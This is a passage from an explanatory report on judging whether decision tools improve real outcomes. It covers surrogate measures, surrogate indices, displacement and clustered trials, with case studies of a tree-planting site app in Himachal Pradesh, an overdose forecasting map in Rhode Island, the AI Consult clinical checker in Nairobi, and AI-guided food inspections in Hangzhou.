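### Can an early measure replace a late one?

Even a well-designed trial takes years when the outcome is a grown tree. Researchers may instead use a surrogate, an early measure used in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. For ePSA, a surrogate could be the number of site changes, the ratings of the planted sites or tree survival after one year.

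The statistician Ross Prentice published the classic criteria for a surrogate in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the final outcome, and the surrogate must predict that outcome. Once researchers know the surrogate's value, also knowing who received the treatment must not help them predict the outcome any better.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides it into two requirements: the treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. A guard's diligence could be such a factor, because a diligent guard waters saplings in the first year and keeps goats away for the next nine. Early survival would then predict late survival partly because diligent guards improve both. If an app raised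 early survival without making guards more diligent, a forecast based on old plantings would exaggerate the app's long-term benefit.

Site changes are a poor surrogate by this standard, because the same number of moves can help or harm.

Survival after one year is more closely related to the final outcome, but it can still improve while that outcome gets worse. Suppose an app recommends that crews plant in shady ground beside existing trees. First-year survival rises from 70 to 80 percent, but the saplings then get too little light, and the share of first-year survivors still alive after ten years falls from 70 to 50 percent. Overall ten-year survival drops from 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) to 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

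Online companies have seen such reversals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook stopped applying some quality rules, including those against clickbait, when ranking certain users' feeds. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. The 26 experts at the workshop behind the paper largely agreed that such reversals are rare. That is only mildly reassuring for foresters, because the companies usually want to predict a few months ahead, not decades.

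### Combining several early measures

A single early measure may miss part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. For tree planting, researchers would first use old plantings to work out how early measures predict ten-year survival. They might find, for example, that:

predicted ten-year survival = 0.6 × first-year survival − 0.2 × share of saplings damaged by animals

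Researchers would then apply the formula to a new experiment. If first-year survival is 75 percent with the app and animals damage 10 percent of the saplings, the index is 45 − 2 = 43 percent. If the figures without the app are 70 and 15 percent, the index is 42 − 3 = 39 percent. The app's estimated long-term benefit is the difference, 4 percentage points, which researchers can calculate without waiting ten years.

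Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. Treatment in the new experiment must be as good as randomly assigned, which randomisation ensures. The early measures together must meet Prentice's last condition. The relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. This last assumption could easily fail in Himachal Pradesh. Dialogue Earth reports that government plantations there used mostly pine until the 1990s and have since included more native broad-leaved trees. A formula based on the old pine plantations might therefore not work for young oaks.

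An index can also be good enough for some purposes and not others. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared predictions from two weeks of Netflix data with results after two months. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79 percent had a significant benefit at two months. But the index would have approved only 65 percent of all the changes that had such a benefit. Netflix can make up for missed improvements by running more short tests, which isn't an option for a forest department that tries one app a year.

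Sigerson and colleagues report that experts prefer surrogates based on past experiments to those based on ordinary records, because hidden factors can make the latter misleading. Learning a good surrogate this way takes many long experiments. Few online platforms have enough of these, although large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

A forest department would need similar evidence before accepting site changes as a surrogate for survival. It could give the app to randomly chosen ranges in each of, say, 20 forest divisions, and record both site changes and later survival. If survival rose most in the divisions where the app caused the most site changes, and hardly at all where it caused none, the department could use site changes to forecast the app's benefit in the next division. The forecast would apply only to similar land, species and officers, and the department would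 need to check it again after a major update to the scoring.

### What the move costs elsewhere

The fourth premise concerns displacement, in which a gain in one place causes a loss in another. In the earlier example, planting 5,000 saplings at a site with 60 percent survival instead of 40 percent gained 1,000 living trees. But if the new site is far from a road and the budget then covers only 4,000 saplings, 2,400 survive instead of 2,000, a gain of only 400. If the longer journey also delays planting until the rains are nearly over, and survival falls to 50 percent, 2,000 trees survive, the same number as at the original site.

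Officers may also compete for the same land, since so little of the state has a high rating. Suppose two officers have one good site and one poor site between them. The officer with the app claims the good site, and the other gets the poor one. Researchers who compared the two officers would attribute the whole difference in tree survival to the app, although the total number of surviving trees would be the same if the officers had swapped sites. To avoid this, researchers can randomise whole forest divisions and count the surviving trees across each one.

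Some of the losses may fall on people who don't use the app. Dialogue Earth describes research on 64 plantations in Kangra district, where the Gaddi community herds sheep and goats. The plantations reduced fodder, encouraged invasive plants and blocked the herders' seasonal routes. Some herders moved their routes to neighbouring Mandi district. If their animals eat young trees there, a count of trees at the new plantation overstates even the overall gain in trees.

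ePSA's rules exclude grassland and alpine pasture, but the Gaddis also use forests, and the scoring favours land with open forest. A move to a higher-rated site could therefore fence off better grazing than the original site had. A guard at Badukhar told Rana and Varshney that the app records information about grazing, so the department may already have some of the data it needs to compare the two sites. It should also ask the herders, who would not be included in any survey of the app's users.

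## What has been found when tools were followed to their outcomes?

An outcome study counts what a tool is meant to change, such as overdoses, patients who get worse or trees that survive. It has to continue after users have answered the last questionnaire, and it needs a comparison with people or places that did not have the tool. Researchers have set up such studies for an overdose map in Rhode Island and an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics, and have done part of this for food inspections in China.

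### Ways to measure an outcome

The most convincing comparisons are randomised. When a tool advises on individual cases, researchers can randomise the cases. Many field tools advise on places or teams, so researchers randomise whole towns, clinics or forest divisions. This limits spillover, in which the comparison group gets some of the benefit indirectly, according to *Evaluating the Combined Effects of an Adverse Childhood Experiences–Focused Family Advocate Model*, the protocol for a trial in 36 New Jersey communities.

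In a staggered roll-out, everyone eventually gets the programme, but in random order. The HEALing Communities Study, which helped 67 US communities choose and carry out measures against opioid overdoses, used this design. *Increasing access* reports that one group began in January 2020 and the other in July 2022. A forest department might accept this more readily than leaving half of its divisions out for good. But once the second group starts, there is no longer a comparison group without the programme, so slow effects are hard to measure.

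Where nobody can randomise, researchers can compare changes over time in places with and without the programme. *Neighborhood Environmental Interventions and Opioid Overdose Rates* did this in Philadelphia, where the city had directed its effort at the neighbourhood with the most overdose deaths. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change with the programme − change without it

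Suppose sapling survival rises from 45 to 55 percent in divisions that adopt an app, and from 50 to 56 percent in the others. The app's estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the app. If the department gave the app to divisions that had just opened better nurseries, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of the nurseries.

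Randomising groups has a price, because cases within a group tend to resemble each other. Researchers multiply the sample size they would otherwise need by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, used earlier to measure how alike one officer's decisions are. In an earlier example, detecting a 2-point rise in average survival required about 3,500 plantings with an app and 3,500 without. If the department randomises forest ranges with 40 plantings each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Each side of the comparison then needs about 10,300 plantings, spread over 258 ranges.

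Adding cases to the same groups helps only up to a point, because the effective number of observations cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. With 39 towns and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 390, even if each town contains thousands of cases.

### Overdose forecasts in Rhode Island

The PROVIDENT trial randomised all 39 cities and towns in Rhode Island. Its machine-learning model forecasts overdose deaths in each of 809 neighbourhoods (census block groups) and lists the 20 percent at highest risk. Those neighbourhoods had about 40 percent of the overdose deaths in the following six months. A listed neighbourhood therefore had about 2.7 times as many deaths, on average, as an unlisted one.

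Three organisations that hand out naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), clean syringes and other supplies used the forecasts on an interactive map. In the intervention towns, the map highlighted the high-risk neighbourhoods. It hid the model's forecasts for neighbourhoods in the control towns behind cross-hatching. Staff could still click on those neighbourhoods to see their population figures, and every town kept its usual overdose reports.

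Even perfect use of the list could have only a small effect on total deaths in the state. Suppose the listed neighbourhoods account for 40 percent of deaths, the forecasts bring extra outreach to half of them, and the outreach prevents one in ten deaths there. Total deaths in towns with the forecasts would fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 percent, which would be very hard to detect with 39 towns.

Outreach workers may also have already known much of what was on the list. Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, found that 7.9 percent of neighbourhoods were on the list in all six rounds of forecasts, making up about 40 percent of it each time. Workers were more likely to learn something new from the forecasts about the 18.7 percent of neighbourhoods that moved on and off the list.

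### From clicks to outreach

In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues used the map's logs to test whether the forecasts attracted attention. They compared clicks on high-risk neighbourhoods whose status the map showed with clicks on those whose status it hid. The ratios in the last column adjust for earlier clicks and forecasts, recent non-fatal overdoses, and differences in population.

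| Period | Clicked, risk shown | Clicked, risk hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 – June 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| June – Nov 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| Nov 2022 – July 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| July – Dec 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
| Dec 2023 – July 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

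A ratio of 1 would mean showing the forecast made no difference. The evidence for an effect is clear in the first and fourth periods, borderline in the second, weak in the third and absent in the fifth. The intervals may be too narrow, because all the clicks came from only 36 people.

The forecasts seem to have redirected users' attention more than they increased it. In each of the last three periods, users clicked on a smaller share of neighbourhoods in the intervention towns than in the control towns (29 percent compared with 38 percent in the third period, for example), skipping places that the map showed as lower risk. A tool for rationing effort should have this effect, provided the forecasts are right.

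Over the whole study, the 36 users clicked on 630 of the 809 neighbourhoods and submitted assessment or planning surveys for 84, or about 13 percent of those they clicked on. An assessment survey describes a neighbourhood's needs and resources, and a planning survey lists what staff propose to do there, so neither records whether outreach took place.

Some of the clicking was also part of the organisations' arrangement with the researchers. The trial team asked each organisation to log in at least once every six months to view the high-risk neighbourhoods, and to assess at least one neighbourhood of its choice. The organisations received $200 an hour for attending training and follow-up sessions, plus iPads for outreach work. Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) report these details in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*. They held three focus groups with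 15 staff between April and June 2022.

The staff described being short of people, computers and time, and some spoke of the trauma of losing clients. Several trusted their own knowledge and their clients' word over any map. One said "we still go to the same places", referring to the health department's maps of recent overdoses rather than to the forecasts. Another experienced worker thought that maps in general would "probably be helpful for other people". Yet users had clicked on 92 percent of the highlighted neighbourhoods in the first period, which ended around the time of these conversations.

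Others used the forecasting map in their work. One worker looked up the busiest spots before visiting unfamiliar areas, and another was impressed that the map had already flagged a place where overdoses later rose. Participants probably leaned towards praise in the focus groups, because the people running the groups belonged to the trial team and had met them before, so the scepticism that was openly expressed is more believable.

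### Counting overdoses

PROVIDENT's main outcome is the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The trial ended in August 2024, and its results were posted to the US trial registry (NCT05096429) on 9 April 2026, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces registry entries.

How researchers count non-fatal overdoses can affect such a result. *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data from the Environment (PROVIDENT)* (Marshall, Alexander-Scott and colleagues, 2022), the trial's protocol, specifies emergency department visits, while the registry entry uses ambulance runs. Both counts depend on somebody seeking help. If outreach workers persuade more people to call an ambulance, recorded non-fatal overdoses could rise while deaths fall. A combined total could then hide the fall in deaths, so it makes sense to also look at deaths separately.

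Displacement is also possible, because the same three organisations worked in both groups of towns. If they moved staff from a control town to a highlighted neighbourhood elsewhere, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit to the state.

The HEALing Communities Study covered more communities and offered far more than a map, but still found no clear effect on deaths. Its communities carried out 615 measures, such as distributing naloxone and expanding treatment. According to NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period*, there were 47.2 opioid-related overdose deaths per 100,000 people in the communities with the programme between July 2021 and June 2022, and 51.7 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 235 of the 615 measures had started when that year began, so the trial mostly tested a programme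 that was still starting up. A map that only suggests where to send naloxone also depends on the slow work of putting such measures in place.

### Warnings for clinicians in Nairobi

The evidence is more complete for AI Consult, a tool belonging to Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. As an officer types up a visit, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check for mistakes. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up warning but doesn't have to act on it.

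Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded its warnings but did not show them. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which funded the study.

All 36 clinicians who answered an anonymous survey said the tool had improved the quality of their care, and 75 percent called the improvement substantial. These 36 were 63 percent of the 57 clinicians with the tool, so a majority would have been positive even if all the others had disliked it. Clinicians also gave a thumbs up to 94.5 percent of the responses they rated, though they rated only one response in eight.

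But at first the tool hardly changed what clinicians did. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda watched clinicians at work and found that the software often gave its advice too late, a fault that testing before the launch had missed. It fixed the delay and began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached the others and each clinician received their own rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers. The share of these visits then fell to 20 percent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent in the other.

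The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and the campaign. A health service that installed AI Consult without the coaching might see results closer to those of the first month, when treatment errors fell by 4 percent and the confidence interval included no change.

The measure also has a loophole. AI Consult sees only what the clinician types, so a clinician who wants a better rank can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient any differently. To check the care itself, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians review notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. These are the results after the first month:

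| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a large effect. Together with the 13 percent reduction, it implies that physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

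But the physicians saw only the notes. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who examined a patient properly but wrote little down could look careless. This probably explains part of the large fall in history-taking errors, and less of the fall in wrong prescriptions. The physicians' judgements were also fairly inconsistent. When two of them reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 22 to 29 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

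Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and found no clear benefit from the tool. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the rest. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of the quality of their care. Patients were less likely to seek help outside Penda when a physician had judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9 percent) than when the medicines were all appropriate (12.3 percent). Presumably some patients who wanted an antibiotic went elsewhere when an officer rightly refused one. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make this measure look worse.

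### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial designed to measure patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

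Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23 percent of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9 percent of those in the other group.

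The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Five fewer failures per 1,000 would be very good value for a tool that costs four US cents per patient.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 10,800 patients per group, even if every patient is independent. With about 91 patients per officer, a ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of about 1.9 and raise the requirement to more than 20,000 per group.

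Results on quality of care were mixed. Experts rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. There were similar gains for diagnoses and the completeness of notes. But when the researchers looked at specific actions, they found no clear improvement in prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, treating high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. Officers with the tool were slightly less likely to identify patients as being at risk of diabetes (50 percent, compared with 54). Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they are a reason to doubt that better notes always reflected better care. The University of Birmingham titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

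The officers' response to warnings may be one reason for the weak effect. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5 percent fully, 57.3 percent partly and 23.2 percent not at all. In 72 percent of cases, the experts considered the officer's response unjustified.

Spillover could also have hidden some of the benefit. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, and in the earlier survey one clinician had noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI". During the first study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. Many of them probably took part in the second trial. If some were randomly assigned to the group without AI Consult, they would have kept those habits, and the tool would look less useful than it is.

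These results are consistent with clinicians' reports that the tool has saved a patient from harm. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without AI Consult's warning. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, a clinician who sees a few thousand patients a year will have several such stories, even though the overall failure rate changes too little for one person to notice.

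### Food inspections in Hangzhou

In October 2024, food inspectors in the Chinese city of Hangzhou tried two sampling plans, each covering 100 batches. Officials drew up one plan unaided and the other after seeing an AI model's risk score for each type of site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* that the inspectors found 11 violations under the AI-guided plan and nine under the manual one.

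| Type of site | Risk score | Violations, manual plan | Violations, AI-guided plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 0.99 | 7 of 37 | 3 of 15 |
| Small grocery stores | 0.92 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 15 |
| Other | 0.89 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 15 |
| Small restaurants | 0.86 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 13 |
| Medium restaurants | 0.73 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 14 |
| Large restaurants | 0.61 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 14 |
| Wholesale markets | 0.18 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
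| Fresh food stores | 0.04 | 0 of 23 | Not sampled |
| Supermarkets | 0.01–0.02 | Not sampled | Not sampled |

Two extra violations are very weak evidence of a difference between the two plans. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 10 percentage points, and a study would need about 3,500 batches per plan to reliably detect a rise from 9 to 11 percent. The paper also does not describe random assignment of sites to the plans.

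The table is more informative about how officials used the scores. They dropped the sites with the lowest scores and then spread the batches almost evenly over the rest, as Wang and colleagues point out. Wholesale markets got 14 batches and farmers' markets 15, although the model had rated farmers' markets as far riskier beforehand. Across both plans, 10 of the 52 batches from farmers' markets failed, or 19 percent. In hindsight, moving the 14 wholesale batches there would have turned up about three more violations at that rate.

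Wang and colleagues count the decision to skip fresh food stores as a success, since the 23 batches sent there under the manual plan turned up no violations. However, with so few batches, the violation rate could still be as high as about 12 percent (the 95 percent upper limit). Shopkeepers might also become less careful once they realise inspectors have stopped coming.

The goal is for fewer people to get sick. Counting violations found measures this more closely than counting clicks on a map, but still indirectly. A plan could find many mislabelled products and miss the one contaminated delivery, so the department would have to weight violations by how dangerous they are.

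### Where the benefits were lost

In Rhode Island, it was doubtful whether looking at a forecast led to changes in outreach routes. In Hangzhou, officials changed their plan but ignored most of the detail in the scores. The effects extended further in Nairobi, where clinicians resolved more warnings and physicians found fewer errors, but the gain for patients was too small to detect.

One reason is that most of Penda's patients would have recovered anyway. A tool can prevent only the failures that would otherwise happen, which were about 20 per 1,000 patients in the trial. The first study suggests about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, and the second suggests about five fewer treatment failures. If both estimates are right, clinicians have to avoid about 14 errors to prevent one failure. The other 13 errors may still do harm that a 14-day follow-up would not show. Unnecessary antibiotics,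 for example, encourage resistant bacteria.

Users' opinions of a tool can be more or less favorable than its measured results. Penda's clinicians were unanimously positive in their survey, but the trial did not confirm a benefit to patients. In the Dutch survey described earlier, users were doubtful, but treatment results were better. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### What is known about the trees

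Tree planting has more room for improvement than primary care in Nairobi. *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods* found that planting in Himachal Pradesh had not, on average, raised canopy cover. This shows that ePSA's users have a serious problem to solve, but it cannot show whether the app works, because the study evaluated planting programmes and not ePSA. The benefit of choosing better sites depends on why the plantings failed. If the main causes were grazing and neglect, saplings on better sites would die too.

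Rana and Varshney's survey took place in the same year as the planting, too early to count surviving trees. But the saplings from that season are now six years old, and the app rated all 1,546 sites. Officers planted many sites despite a poor rating, so there are outcomes for those sites too.

A department that visited every site could compare roughly 1,030 poorly rated plantings with 515 better-rated ones. If the plantings were independent, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7.5 percentage points in their success rates. Because some plantings share droughts or officers, the difference would have to be larger to be detected as reliably. Officers may also have picked the best of the poorly rated land, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they are. Still, if the better-rated sites did no better after six years, there would be little reason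 to persuade officers to move plantings to them.
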